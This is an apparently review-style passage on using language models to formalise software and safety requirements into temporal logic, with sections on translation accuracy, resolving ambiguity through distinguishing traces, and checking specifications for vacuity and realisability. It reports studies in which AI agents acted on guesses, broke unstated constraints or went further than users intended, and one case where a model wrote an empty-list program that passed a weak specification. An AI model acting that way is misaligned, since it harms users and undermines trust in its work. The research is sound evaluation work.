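*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, August 2026) best shows how newer models handle ordinary requirements. The researchers chose 15 requirements from seven documents in PURE, a public collection, and had six models translate each requirement five times. The prompts included two examples but no list of propositions. The researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand and accepted any that fitted the requirement's meaning.

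| Model | Correct at the first attempt | At least one correct in five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron | 69% | 93% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% |

The right-hand column is less useful than it looks, because someone still has to recognise the correct formula among the five. Agreement between attempts doesn't reliably identify it either. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but the least consistent, and only 37% of its pairs of attempts had the same structure. In several cases, its formulas differed in structure but expressed the same rule.

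The much lower figure of 46.5% for SpecVerify, a tool from the University of Manchester, measures how often verification finished rather than how accurate the translations were. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn 58 requirements for nine Lockheed Martin systems into assertions in the program code. A verifier then tried to prove or refute the assertions, and it finished for 27 of the 58. Most of the rest timed out. Of the 58 translations, 46 (79.3%) were logically equivalent to properties that people had written by hand. Thirteen of the 27 completed cases came from one simplified autopilot, and the researchers label those 13 as training cases.

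Some differences between Claude's properties and the handwritten ones were not clearly Claude's fault. In one case, the human team had added the assumption that an aircraft weighs more than zero, which the document never states. In another, the team had mistakenly connected part of a check to a constant zero, so the check would have missed inputs above 50. Claude's version did not have this error.

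Models score lower when they have to specify a whole system instead of a single rule. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on 205 specifications in TLA+, a language for specifying whole systems. At best, 26.6% of runs produced valid TLA+ and 8.6% passed the model checker.

| Study | Material | What counts as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
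| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 varied requirements | A person finds that the formula fits the sentence | 63–83% |
| Wang and colleagues | 58 aerospace requirements | The assertion is equivalent to a handwritten property | 79.3% |
| Tagliaferro and colleagues | 72 queries about robots | The query matches the reference, or an AI judge accepts it | 77.8% |
| Andresel and colleagues | 36 hard sentences | The formula matches one expert's reading | 50–75% |
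| Danso and colleagues | 447 short sentences | A model checker finds the formula equivalent to the reference | 24% on average |
| Bisharat and colleagues | 205 system specifications | The specification passes a model checker | 8.6% at best |

These scores are a poor basis for ranking the methods because the sentences differ in difficulty, some researchers supplied the propositions while others left them to the model, and the marking rules range from generous to strict. With the same model and the same 36 sentences, LTLGuard scored 50.0% when the researchers removed stored examples that resembled the test and accepted only the official reading, and 77.8% when they kept those examples and accepted other fair readings. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) includes a method that reached up to 94.4% on public test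 sets with some human help, and a tool that correctly formalised 71% of 222 car requirements from Bosch, which may well be the more impressive result.

A translation score also doesn't measure how well the earlier steps work. Tagliaferro and colleagues tested each stage of their system on correct, handwritten input. The first stage, which extracts requirements from a description, missed 28 of 71, so in a real run those 28 would never have reached the translator.

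### Typical errors

The errors below are all well-formed, so a parser would accept them.

| Error | Requirement | Wrong translation | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | Whenever c holds, pull up | (G c) → pullup | The rule applies only if c holds at every step for ever |
| Wrong trigger | Every message is eventually delivered | G F delivered | Deliveries must continue for ever, even if nobody sends a message |
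| Implication instead of equivalence | Override is permitted except in state e | G(¬e → permitted) | The rule says nothing about state e, so permitting an override there breaks no rule |
| Wrong proposition | No request shall be granted | G ¬request | The rule forbids asking instead of granting |
| Wrong count | The door stays closed for more than 7 seconds | The formula checks seconds 1 to 6 and 8 | The door could be open at second 7 |

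Danso and colleagues found that misplaced temporal operators were the main source of error. The first row shows a simple case, in which moving one bracket turns a useful rule into one that almost never applies. The examples of a wrong trigger and a wrong proposition come from the LTLGuard tests, where the model translated "Every request is eventually granted" correctly but dropped the trigger from a sentence with the same structure about messages.

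The third error was the most persistent in the August study. The requirement allows a manual override except during EMCON or HERO, two military conditions that restrict radio emissions, HERO because the emissions could set off munitions. GPT 5-mini wrote a formula in which the system permits an override if neither condition is active. When either one is active, the "if" part is false, so the whole formula is true whatever the system does. To forbid the override in those cases, the formula must state that the system permits it *if and only if* neither condition is active. Across all six models, only 17% of attempts at this requirement were correct.

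Another short requirement allows only the person who started a call to talk, while everyone else can only listen. Most of the formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both, and 27% were correct. Together, these two requirements produced about 40% of the wrong formulas in the study. The models made no mistakes on a longer requirement about retrying a failed connection, which Newcomb and Ochoa had rated as hard. Its wording closely followed the pattern of trigger, response and "until", which made it easy to translate. Length is therefore a poor guide to which formulas need the closest review, and words such as "only", "except" and "may" are probably a better one.

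Badly chosen propositions were also common. Some models packed several events into one proposition. Others created separate propositions for "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" instead of negating the first. A verifier treats these as unrelated, so it would consider traces in which the connection both succeeds and fails. Supplying the propositions in advance would avoid much of this but would give the engineer more work.

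Counting errors should be the easiest to eliminate. The small model that Meng and colleagues used translated 9 of the 19 landing-gear requirements perfectly. Eight more were nearly right, and all eight contained "more than N seconds". To translate that, the model had to write one "next" operator for each second. Ordinary software could do the counting if the model only had to write "for more than 7 seconds" in a fixed form.

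Newer models rarely make syntax errors. In the August study, reviewers noted 2 cases of wrong syntax, compared with 32 of missing content, 29 of badly formed propositions and 23 of formulas that could be true even when the system broke the requirement. Models released since then probably make fewer of these errors too, but they still can't supply information that a requirement leaves out. For example, one of LTLGuard's test sentences, in which a system "shall eventually reach a safe state", can be read in two ways. The model wrote F safe, which the system satisfies by being safe once, while the reference was G F safe, which requires the system to keep returning to safety forever.

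## Settling ambiguous requirements with examples and questions

When a sentence has two reasonable readings, even a perfect translator can't tell which one its author meant. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader would keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another would remove every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4].

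A language model typically responds with one line of Python, `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`, which keeps one copy of each number. The code runs and gives no sign that the model chose between two readings. Someone who wanted to remove every number that repeats may not notice the mistake for a long time, because both readings give the same result for any list without repeats. Lahiri resolves the ambiguity with a condition that a program can check: every number in the result must occur exactly once in the original list, and every number that occurs exactly once in the original must be in the result. But nobody will write this condition until someone has noticed the ambiguity and asked about it.

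### How often models ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous. The answer to "Who played Annie?", for instance, depends on which film the person means. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when simply asked the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but only on about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models tested are old (GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 were among the newest). Many also called clear questions ambiguous, so the 60% to 80% may overstate how well they recognised ambiguity.

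Newer agents also rarely ask for clarification. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions for three "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. The agents asked in 0% to 18.1% of runs, depending on the agent and the type of question. They usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When a question about using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned tonsils, the agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the experiment, the citations supported the text about as well as they did when the questions were complete, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

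A missing prohibition is even harder for an agent to notice. In *AM-Bench* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues took 48 computer tasks and blurred or removed either the goal, the context, or the constraints on what the agent was allowed to do. They ran five recent models in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context). When the constraints were missing, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke at least one intended constraint every time they finished.

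Huang and colleagues also estimated how often the agents would have succeeded if someone had fully answered every question they asked. The success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing. An agent without a goal soon gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but it can carry on without knowing about a prohibition. This is a problem for safety specifications, which consist largely of prohibitions.

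In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the damage such guesses can do. They gave coding agents routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a program or silencing an alert, with instructions that ranged from explicit to vague. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or went further than the user intended. Vague references such as "the old one" were the main reason agents changed the wrong thing. The agents were hardly more cautious when there were signs that a mistake would spread to shared systems.

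*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people also seldom asked about an ambiguous reference and usually acted on an assumption, while models sometimes did ask. Developers can make agents ask more often. In the AM-Bench runs, the same five models asked in 26.6% of the incomplete tasks in one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to clarify, which asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and clear. But *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, points out that users cannot answer every question, and that excess questions waste their effort and fill the model's context with irrelevant information.

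### Asking about a case

In another method, a program has the model write several candidate specifications for the same sentence, searches for a case on which they disagree, and asks the person about that case. The model doesn't have to notice the ambiguity itself. For the list of numbers, the program could ask, "Should [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] become [1, 2, 3, 4]?" The person judges an example instead of reading code or logic. Open-ended interviews ask broader questions, which are better at bringing up matters that nobody has yet put into words.

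For rules about time, the case to ask about is a distinguishing trace, which one candidate rule allows and another forbids. A model checker can search for such a trace. If none exists, the candidates are equivalent and no question is needed.

The "upon" and "whenever" versions of the autopilot requirement, for example, differ on whether a single pull-up is enough while the aircraft stays outside its limits. In the following trace, the pilot is never in control, the system is supported, and nothing fails.

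| Step | Outside limits? | What the autopilot does | "Upon … immediately" | "Whenever … immediately" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Commands a pull-up | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| 2 | Yes | Nothing | Satisfied | Broken |
| 3 | Yes | Nothing | Satisfied | Broken |
| 4 | No | Nothing | Satisfied | Satisfied |

A tool could ask an engineer: "The aircraft is outside its limits for three readings in a row. The autopilot commands a pull-up at the first reading and then stops. Is that acceptable?" The "upon" candidate allows this trace and the "whenever" candidate forbids it, so the tool discards "whenever" if the engineer accepts the trace and "upon" if not. Asking about a trace in which the autopilot pulls up at all three readings would not help the tool choose, because both candidates allow it.

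The engineer has to judge whether the behaviour is permissible, not whether it is ideal. Someone who would prefer a longer pull-up but finds a short one acceptable should accept the trace. A tool should make this clear, because an engineer who rejects everything less than ideal will get a rule that is too strict.

A real requirement is usually ambiguous in more than one place. ARTEMIS, the tool by Mendoza and colleagues, therefore has the model split the requirement into parts and suggest several readings of each part in FRETish. The user first checks that the split hasn't lost or added anything. The user then answers questions about one part at a time, while the tool hides the signals that belong to the others. For "shall latch an autopilot pullup", for example, the traces show only whether the pull-up is on.

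Splitting the sentence does little to reduce the number of questions. Two readings of "exceeding sensor limits" and nine of "latch" make 18 combinations, and it takes up to five well-chosen questions to find the right one, whether the tool treats the two phrases together or separately. Splitting does make each question easier. In the experiments by Mendoza and colleagues, traces contained 3.33 signals on average.

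### Choosing the best case

When there are many candidates, some traces are much more useful than others. For each trace t, let a(t) be the number of remaining candidates that allow it and f(t) the number that forbid it. If the person accepts the trace, the program can discard the f(t) candidates that forbid it. If the person rejects it, the program can discard the other a(t). The smaller of these two numbers is what the question is certain to achieve, so ARTEMIS looks for the trace that makes it as large as possible:

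choose t to maximise min(a(t), f(t))

The best possible trace splits the remaining candidates in half, so k answers reduce n candidates to about n/2ᵏ. Getting down to one candidate therefore takes about log₂(n) answers, or about ten for a thousand candidates.

An older tool, LTLTalk, picks the two most likely candidates and asks about a trace that only one of them allows. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate. In the worst case it eliminates only one, so the tool needs n − 1 answers for n candidates, or 999 for a thousand.

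With nine candidates, the most even split is four and five. If the larger group always survives, nine become five, then three, then two, then one, which takes four answers. No method can guarantee fewer, because three yes-or-no answers have only eight possible combinations. If the smaller group survives the first question, nine become four, then two, then one, which takes three answers. In the example by Mendoza and colleagues, ARTEMIS took three answers to narrow nine readings of "latch" to one, where comparing pairs could have taken eight.

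An even split is not always possible. If the eight candidates are "pull up within one second", "within two seconds" and so on up to eight, a trace in which the autopilot pulls up after exactly five seconds satisfies the four loosest rules and breaks the four strictest. Each answer can therefore eliminate half of the remaining candidates. But if the candidates are "pull up after exactly one second and at no other time", "after exactly two seconds and at no other time" and so on, no trace satisfies more than one of them. Each "no" eliminates at most one candidate, and the program may need seven answers. Mendoza and colleagues prove that such sets become vanishingly rare as n grows, if every possible set is equally likely. A language model's candidates are not a random set, though, so the proof is less reassuring than the experiments.

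Finding the best trace can also take a lot of computation, because n candidates can agree and disagree in up to 2ⁿ ways. ARTEMIS reduces this computation by first checking which candidates imply or exclude one another, and by searching in groups of at most ten. It took 19 seconds on average to generate the traces, but about 40 minutes in the slowest case, which is too long for an expert to wait.

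### Results with people and with simulated users

The best evidence from people is about computer programs, not safety rules. TiCoder, the tool in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), asks its user about test cases and discards the programs that contradict the answers. To rank the tests, it groups the programs by whether they pass or fail each one, then divides the size of the smaller group by that of the larger. A test that all programs pass scores 0, and one that splits them evenly scores 1.

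Fifteen programmers, most of them PhD students, tried it on three tasks, each of which was to find the correct program among five suggestions. When they saw all five programs at once, they succeeded 40% of the time. When they first judged whether two test results were right, and the tool removed the programs that contradicted their answers, they succeeded 84% of the time. They also reported less mental effort and took no longer. When they had to supply the expected results themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not a statistically reliable improvement on 40%.

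Some improvement was inevitable, because participants who answered correctly had only three or four programs left to choose from. But that raises the chance of a lucky guess from one in five to at most one in three, much too little to explain the difference. A more serious limitation is that Fakhoury and colleagues chose tests they knew would expose one or two of the faulty programs. The experiment therefore shows that people can use helpful questions well, but not that the tool can find such questions.

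To test that, they used a correct program to answer the questions in place of a user. On one set of tasks, GPT-4's top-ranked program was right 67% of the time without questions, 82% after one question and 84% after five, so most of the improvement came from the first question. A stronger model would probably be right more often without questions and gain less from them.

Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements, including some for a ventilator, an autopilot and nuclear robots. Experts had listed the plausible readings of each requirement, and one ventilator requirement had 64. A method counted as accurate on a requirement if at least one of ten candidates matched a plausible reading. By this measure, ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as the best earlier method with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.43 times as accurate with GPT-4.1. The measure suits a tool that asks questions, because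 the user needs a correct candidate to choose, but it is more generous than scoring a single translation.

On average, ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer traces than LTLTalk to reach a plausible reading, or 2.52 times fewer for requirements with more than ten candidates. The largest reduction was 10.83 times. The most traces any requirement needed was 11 with ARTEMIS and 93 with LTLTalk. A patient engineer might answer 11 questions about an important rule, but hardly anyone would answer 93. For both tools, a program answered the questions by checking each trace against an expert's formula, so these figures leave out the time people take to understand a trace and the mistakes they make.

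Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, generate candidate formulas without a language model. Their program lists every formula up to a certain length, sometimes millions, and keeps those that fit the user's answers so far. It then repeatedly compares its current best guess with a rival formula. In one example, a delivery robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. Instead of writing this rule, the user only has to reject a trace in which the robot picks up two objects before delivering.

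Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher who never made mistakes. It identified every target as long as it compared its guess with all the remaining candidates. For the 20 targets in which events could occur in any order, it needed 16.2 answers on average, including ten about random traces at the start. The 16 targets set in simulated environments took 12.5. The longest formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates, took 20.9 answers on average, close to the roughly 22 (log₂ of 5.1 million) expected from halving the candidates with each answer.

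Which rival came first made surprisingly little difference. Choosing the most even splits reduced the average from 16.2 answers to 15.7. A trace that splits the formulas unevenly still usually eliminates many at once, so the worst case of n − 1 rarely occurs. Together with ARTEMIS's modest average saving, this suggests that the selection rule mainly protects against the occasional requirement that would take 93 questions.

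Stopping too early did much more harm. When the program stopped after finding no disagreement with its three top-ranked rivals, its success rate fell to between 64% and 100% on the first set of targets and between 50% and 80% in the environments, depending on the order of the rivals. Random examples rarely caught these failures; in the environments, 60 random traces exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas. An expert who watches a few typical runs and approves them all may therefore have learned little about whether the rule is right.

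### When the right reading is missing

Asking users about candidate formulas can identify the intended reading only if one of the candidates expresses it. For 31 of the 218 requirements (14.22%), ARTEMIS did not produce a plausible candidate within 1,000 attempts. When testing how many traces a user would have to inspect, Mendoza and colleagues added the experts' formulas to the candidates, so a correct answer was always available. A real project could not do this because it would not yet have the correct formula.

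This can go wrong even when every answer is correct. Suppose the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] contains insulin doses, and a nurse wants to "remove duplicates" because the pump sometimes transmits the same dose twice. This time the patient did receive two separate doses of 2 units, so the original list is correct and the total is 12 units. The model generates only the two usual readings, which are to keep one copy of each repeated value or to delete every copy. The program shows the nurse [1, 2, 3, 4], and the nurse rejects it. The program then selects the only remaining candidate, [1, 3, 4], which totals 8 units and is further from the true total than the 10 units in the list the nurse rejected.

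The program should also show what the last candidate would do and let the person reject it, because rejecting one candidate does not confirm the other. If the person rejects every candidate, the program should return to open questions, such as "What should the list look like?" In this case, the answer would reveal that the program needs the time of each dose.

The autopilot example has a similar problem. After the three answers about "latch", the remaining reading is "at next point pullup", which requires a pull-up at the next step but doesn't require it to stay on. If the engineers meant "latch" literally, the questions established when the pull-up starts but not how long it lasts. Perhaps they wanted it to last until the pilot takes control. A trace with only the pull-up signal could not have shown this possibility, because it leaves out the pilot. Hiding the other signals makes questions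 easier, but it can remove relevant conditions.

Generating every formula, as Roy and Huang do, avoids this problem only for short rules. By their measure, which counts each signal and operator, the "whenever" rule has a length of ten. One run with a length limit of nine and only three signals generated 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The method also cannot find a condition that depends on a signal nobody has listed.

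Missing constraints, the hardest case for the agents in AM-Bench, are just as hard to find this way. If none of the candidates includes noradrenaline, they will not differ on it, and the program will never generate a question about it. A false assumption about the world can also prevent a useful question. Roy and Huang can restrict the traces to those that are possible in a given environment, so people don't have to judge impossible ones. But if the designers of the Warsaw aircraft had used a model in which both landing-gear legs always touch down together, the program would have excluded the trace they most needed to see, in which one leg touches down before the other.

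### Wrong answers and "don't know"

The halving method discards a candidate reading as soon as it conflicts with an answer, so one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the correct reading. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the probability that four answers are all correct is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. For the 11 answers that ARTEMIS's longest case required, it is about 31%.

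A 10% error rate may be optimistic. One of TiCoder's tasks was to find the smallest number missing from a list, starting from zero. Everyone who saw the list [1, 2, 4, 6] with the answer 0 correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. These were programmers working on a short exercise. Cases that distinguish between candidates also tend to be unusual, because sensible candidates mostly agree about ordinary situations. People are more likely to make mistakes on cases they haven't thought about before.

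People can recognise a right answer more easily than they can produce one, which favours yes-or-no questions. But Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might have accepted the wrong answer for that list if the tool had shown them 3. Participants did reject the wrong results in another task, where the tool suggested that "Hello_world" consisted only of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. That error is easier to see than the one in the list, and a wrong step in a trace with several signals is probably harder to spot.

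A tool can catch wrong answers by asking again with a different trace that separates the same candidates, or by asking another expert. Repeating the same trace to the same person is less reliable, because someone who misunderstands it will probably misunderstand it again an hour later. If errors are independent, asking each question until two answers agree lowers the chance of a wrong result from 10% to 2.8% per question. The chance of getting all four questions right rises from 66% to 89%, but the tool needs about nine answers instead of four.

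A program can also lower a candidate's score instead of discarding it. If 10% of the expert's answers are expected to be wrong, the program multiplies the score by 0.9 when the candidate agrees with an answer and by 0.1 when it doesn't. Suppose the expert gives one wrong answer and two right ones about traces that separate the right reading from a rival. The right reading ends with 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 and the rival with 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, so the right reading leads by nine to one despite the mistake. But this method needs more answers to identify a reading with confidence.

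Roy and Huang also found that it helps not to discard candidates too soon. Their simulated teacher could also give general hints, such as that the robot must deliver an object after picking it up. When the program used correct hints to restrict its search, it needed up to 16% fewer answers, but when the hints were wrong, it found the target in only 54% to 74% of runs. When it used hints only to decide which candidates to compare first, wrong hints never prevented it from finding the target. A tool with interview notes should probably also use them to order its comparisons rather than to rule out candidates, because people often state a rule and forget its exceptions.

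People also need a way to avoid guessing. TiCoder's design allows the answer "undefined" for inputs the program was never meant to handle, which eliminates no candidates. Fakhoury and colleagues also consider it essential to let users skip questions. Tests with simulated users tend to overlook this need. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), for example, coding agents question a simulated client that answers from a complete list of requirements, while a real client may never have thought about what the agent is asking.

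When the engineer answers "don't know", the tool should ask why. If the engineer can't read the trace, a plainer description or a diagram may help. If either behaviour would be fine, the engineer should accept the trace, and the tool should look for a rule that allows both. But if the engineer understands the case and nobody has decided what the aircraft should do, the requirement has a gap. The tool should keep both candidates and pass the trace to whoever has the authority to decide.

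## Testing a specification for gaps, contradictions and empty claims

Even after people have chosen a reading of each requirement, the resulting formulas may be wrong. As Lahiri points out, only the user can confirm that a specification is right. However, a machine can often find errors, such as a rule that accepts an obviously bad result or two rules that no system could obey together. These checks take little of anyone's time, so it makes sense to run most of them before experts start their review.

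### Known-good cases and altered ones

A sound specification accepts every correct behaviour, and a complete one rejects every incorrect behaviour. But *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) and *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) use the two words the other way round.

Nobody can list every behaviour, so Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, measures both properties on test cases. Each case pairs an input i with a known correct output o. A specification S is sound on a set of cases T if:

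S(i, o) is true for every (i, o) in T

To measure completeness, a program alters the correct outputs, for example by dropping an element from a list or adding one. Engineers call these alterations mutations. The score is the share that the specification rejects:

completeness = altered cases that S rejects / all altered cases

Suppose a program must find the elements that two lists have in common. For [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct output is [2, 3]. A weak specification requires that every number in the result appears in both lists and that the result has no repeats. The output [2, 3] meets both conditions, so the specification is sound on this case. A stronger version also requires the result to include every number the lists share.

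| Altered output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|
| [] | Accepts | Rejects, because 2 and 3 are missing |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects, because 3 is missing |
| [2, 3, 5] | Rejects, because 5 is in neither list | Rejects for the same reason |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects, because 2 repeats | Rejects for the same reason |

The weak specification rejects two of the four wrong outputs and scores 0.5, while the stronger one rejects all four and scores 1. The ban on repeats is still necessary because [2, 2, 3] satisfies the equivalence.

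GPT-4 wrote the weak version for a collection of programming exercises, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong", the best of three grades. Lahiri's tool gave it a score of 0.6 on different lists. The tool checked 64 of the collection's 153 specifications, and its results matched most of the experts' labels, but it found at least two more "strong" specifications that were too weak. One was for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It only required the result to be at least as large as every difference, so an answer of one million would usually pass. The tool also exposed mistakes in the test cases, where someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25. A correct specification fails such a case, so a failed soundness check sometimes means the test case is wrong.

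Using an equivalence does not always help. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a specification for sorting a list and removing duplicates. It requires a number to be in the result if and only if it is in the original list and occurs exactly once in the result. An empty result satisfies this, because both sides of the equivalence are false for every number. A model wrote a program that returns an empty list for every input, and the proof checker accepted it.

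The test cases for rules about time are traces. If the autopilot rule omits the clause about the pilot, it rejects a known-good trace in which the pilot dives on purpose and the autopilot does nothing. If the rule only requires a pull-up "eventually", it accepts an altered trace in which the pull-up comes too late.

When testing a specification, the cases it should reject matter as much as the cases it should accept. Agarwal and colleagues had models write specifications for 581 competitive programming problems. They took many of their test cases from "hacks", which are inputs that contestants design to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 77.8% of its specifications passing every case. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 57.8%, but would have scored 76.6% if the researchers had used only cases to accept. The researchers had given the models sample cases to accept but none to reject,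 which may explain part of the gap. A safety team could draw similar test cases from reports of accidents and near misses.

Some specifications can't be run on a case, so a program has to prove that they accept it. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote specifications that passed for only 28% of the problems. But when the same model tried to prove that specifications written by human experts accepted their correct cases, it succeeded for only 30%, so the low score seems to reflect the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of the specifications. Although a successful proof is good evidence, a failed one may mean either that the specification is wrong or that the prover is too weak. Agarwal and colleagues largely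 avoided this problem by compiling specifications into ordinary programs that they could run.

### Contradictions and impossible demands

Other checks need no test cases. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into logic. They then used a solver to answer four questions. A solver is a program that either finds values that make a set of formulas true or proves that no such values exist. Most of the requirements have the form "if p, then q", where p is the trigger and q is the response.

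| Check | Question for the solver |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Can all the requirements hold at the same time? |
| Vacuity | Can the trigger p ever occur? |
| Violatability | Can p be true while q is false? |
| Redundancy | Can a machine break this requirement while meeting all the others? |

A "no" on any of these checks is a warning. The 64 requirements passed the first three checks, but the solver flagged two as redundant. One of these covers what happens when the pressure in the line to the vein falls below its lower limit. Another requirement keeps the pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so logically it can never fall that low. But a loose needle can lower the pressure whatever the specification requires, and an engineer who deleted the "redundant" rule might remove the protection against this. Hall and Eiers treat redundancy as a reason to look again, not as proof of an error.

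They also altered the requirements, using types of fault from reports of incidents with dialysis machines. The solver compared each altered formula with the original and detected 249 of the 256 alterations. This shows that the logic is sensitive to such changes, but a project with a faulty first draft has no correct version to compare it with.

The consistency check also misses an important kind of conflict. Suppose one rule makes the drug pump stop whenever there is air in the line, and another forbids it to stop while it delivers noradrenaline. A solver will find these rules consistent, because both hold as long as air never gets into a noradrenaline line. The pump has no control over that. A stricter check, realisability, asks whether a system could obey the rules whatever happens around it:

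for every sequence of inputs, the system can choose its outputs step by step so that the specification holds

The two pump rules fail this test because the pump has no permitted response when air and noradrenaline occur together. A rule that an alarm must sound one minute before the tube blocks also fails. Some traces satisfy it, but no pump can guarantee it, because the alarm's timing depends on a later event.

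A program can check realisability by trying to construct a suitable system from the formulas, as *Formal Consistency Checking over Specifications in Natural Languages* (2014) describes. FRET, NASA's requirements tool, also has a realisability check. In *Plenty to FRET About*, the check found conflicts between requirements for the dressing robot, and three errors that arose because the rules did not fully define the robot's initial state. The engineers repeated the check after making changes, since a repair can cause a new conflict elsewhere. Several checks ran out of time. The check also ignores probabilities, so it treats "with a probability of at least 99%" as "always" and may report a conflict between two rules that a real system could meet.

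### Rules that never apply

The rule "always, if A then B", or G(A → B), holds if A never happens. Suppose a drug pump must sound an alarm if it detects air while it is stopped, but the air sensor has no power while the pump is stopped. The pump then satisfies the rule even if it has no alarm. A model checker can detect this by replacing B with something impossible and checking the rule again. If the pump still satisfies the rule, B has no effect on the result.

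*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the first formal definition of this problem to 1994, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes vacuity checks as standard in commercial model checkers. A check's result depends on how much information about the system it includes. Hall and Eiers checked each trigger only against background facts, for example that flow rates can't be negative. The low-pressure rule passed, even though the other requirements made its trigger impossible.

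An impossible assumption has the same effect as an impossible trigger. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, a model had to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. A solver could have caught this by looking for a value of x that meets the assumption and finding none.

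The violatability check finds rules that nothing can break, such as the driving instruction that AutoSafeLTL repaired until every possible trip satisfied it. But a rule can pass all these checks and still have the wrong meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 86.2% of one system's formulas were well-formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended formula.

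### Translating the formula back into English

A language model asked whether a formula matches a requirement can miss a mismatch, because reading "sort a list" first may bias it toward interpreting the formula as sorting. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the work between two models. One translates the formula into English without seeing the requirement, and the other compares that translation with the requirement without seeing the formula. In one example, the requirement is to remove the first element of an array, but the translation describes removing the last element, and the second model reports the difference.

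Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formulas, mostly from competition mathematics. About a third of the formulas contained harmless rewrites, such as a double negation, so a model could not score well just by noticing edits. The score was the average of the percentage of faithful formulas accepted and the percentage of faulty ones caught. The two-step method scored 88% to 93%, depending on the formal language, and a single model that saw both texts scored 80% to 84%. The single model reached 83% to 89% when it had the same list of harmless rewrites and typical errors as the two-step method, so part of the gain came from better instructions.

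The rest of the gain came mostly from fewer false alarms. In Lean, one of the four formal languages, the two-step method caught 88% of the faulty formulas, while the single model with the list caught 96%. A safety team might prefer the single model's extra false alarms to missing nearly three times as many errors. The two-step method's advantage shrank with stronger judges and almost disappeared with the strongest, though in that comparison the judge also saw the formula.

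*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds a step. A model translates the English back into logic, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, at least one translation changed the meaning. The first translation may still be wrong even if the formulas match, because a formula that leaves out the noradrenaline exception produces English without the exception, which then produces the same faulty formula.

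All 64 of Hall and Eiers's dialysis requirements passed this round trip, as did 135 of 144 requirements for a pain-relief pump. The other nine passed after one repair. These results mainly show that the later translations were reliable. To test the first translation, someone has to compare the resulting English with the original. Hall and Eiers measured an average similarity in meaning of 96% for the dialysis texts, but a missing "not" may hardly change such a score.

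*FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a program as judge instead of a second language model. The program derives the possible readings of a sentence by fixed linguistic rules and accepts a formula if it is equivalent to at least one of them. This can catch a formula that no reading supports. But if a sentence has two readings, the program accepts either, including one the sentence's writer didn't mean.

### When several models agree

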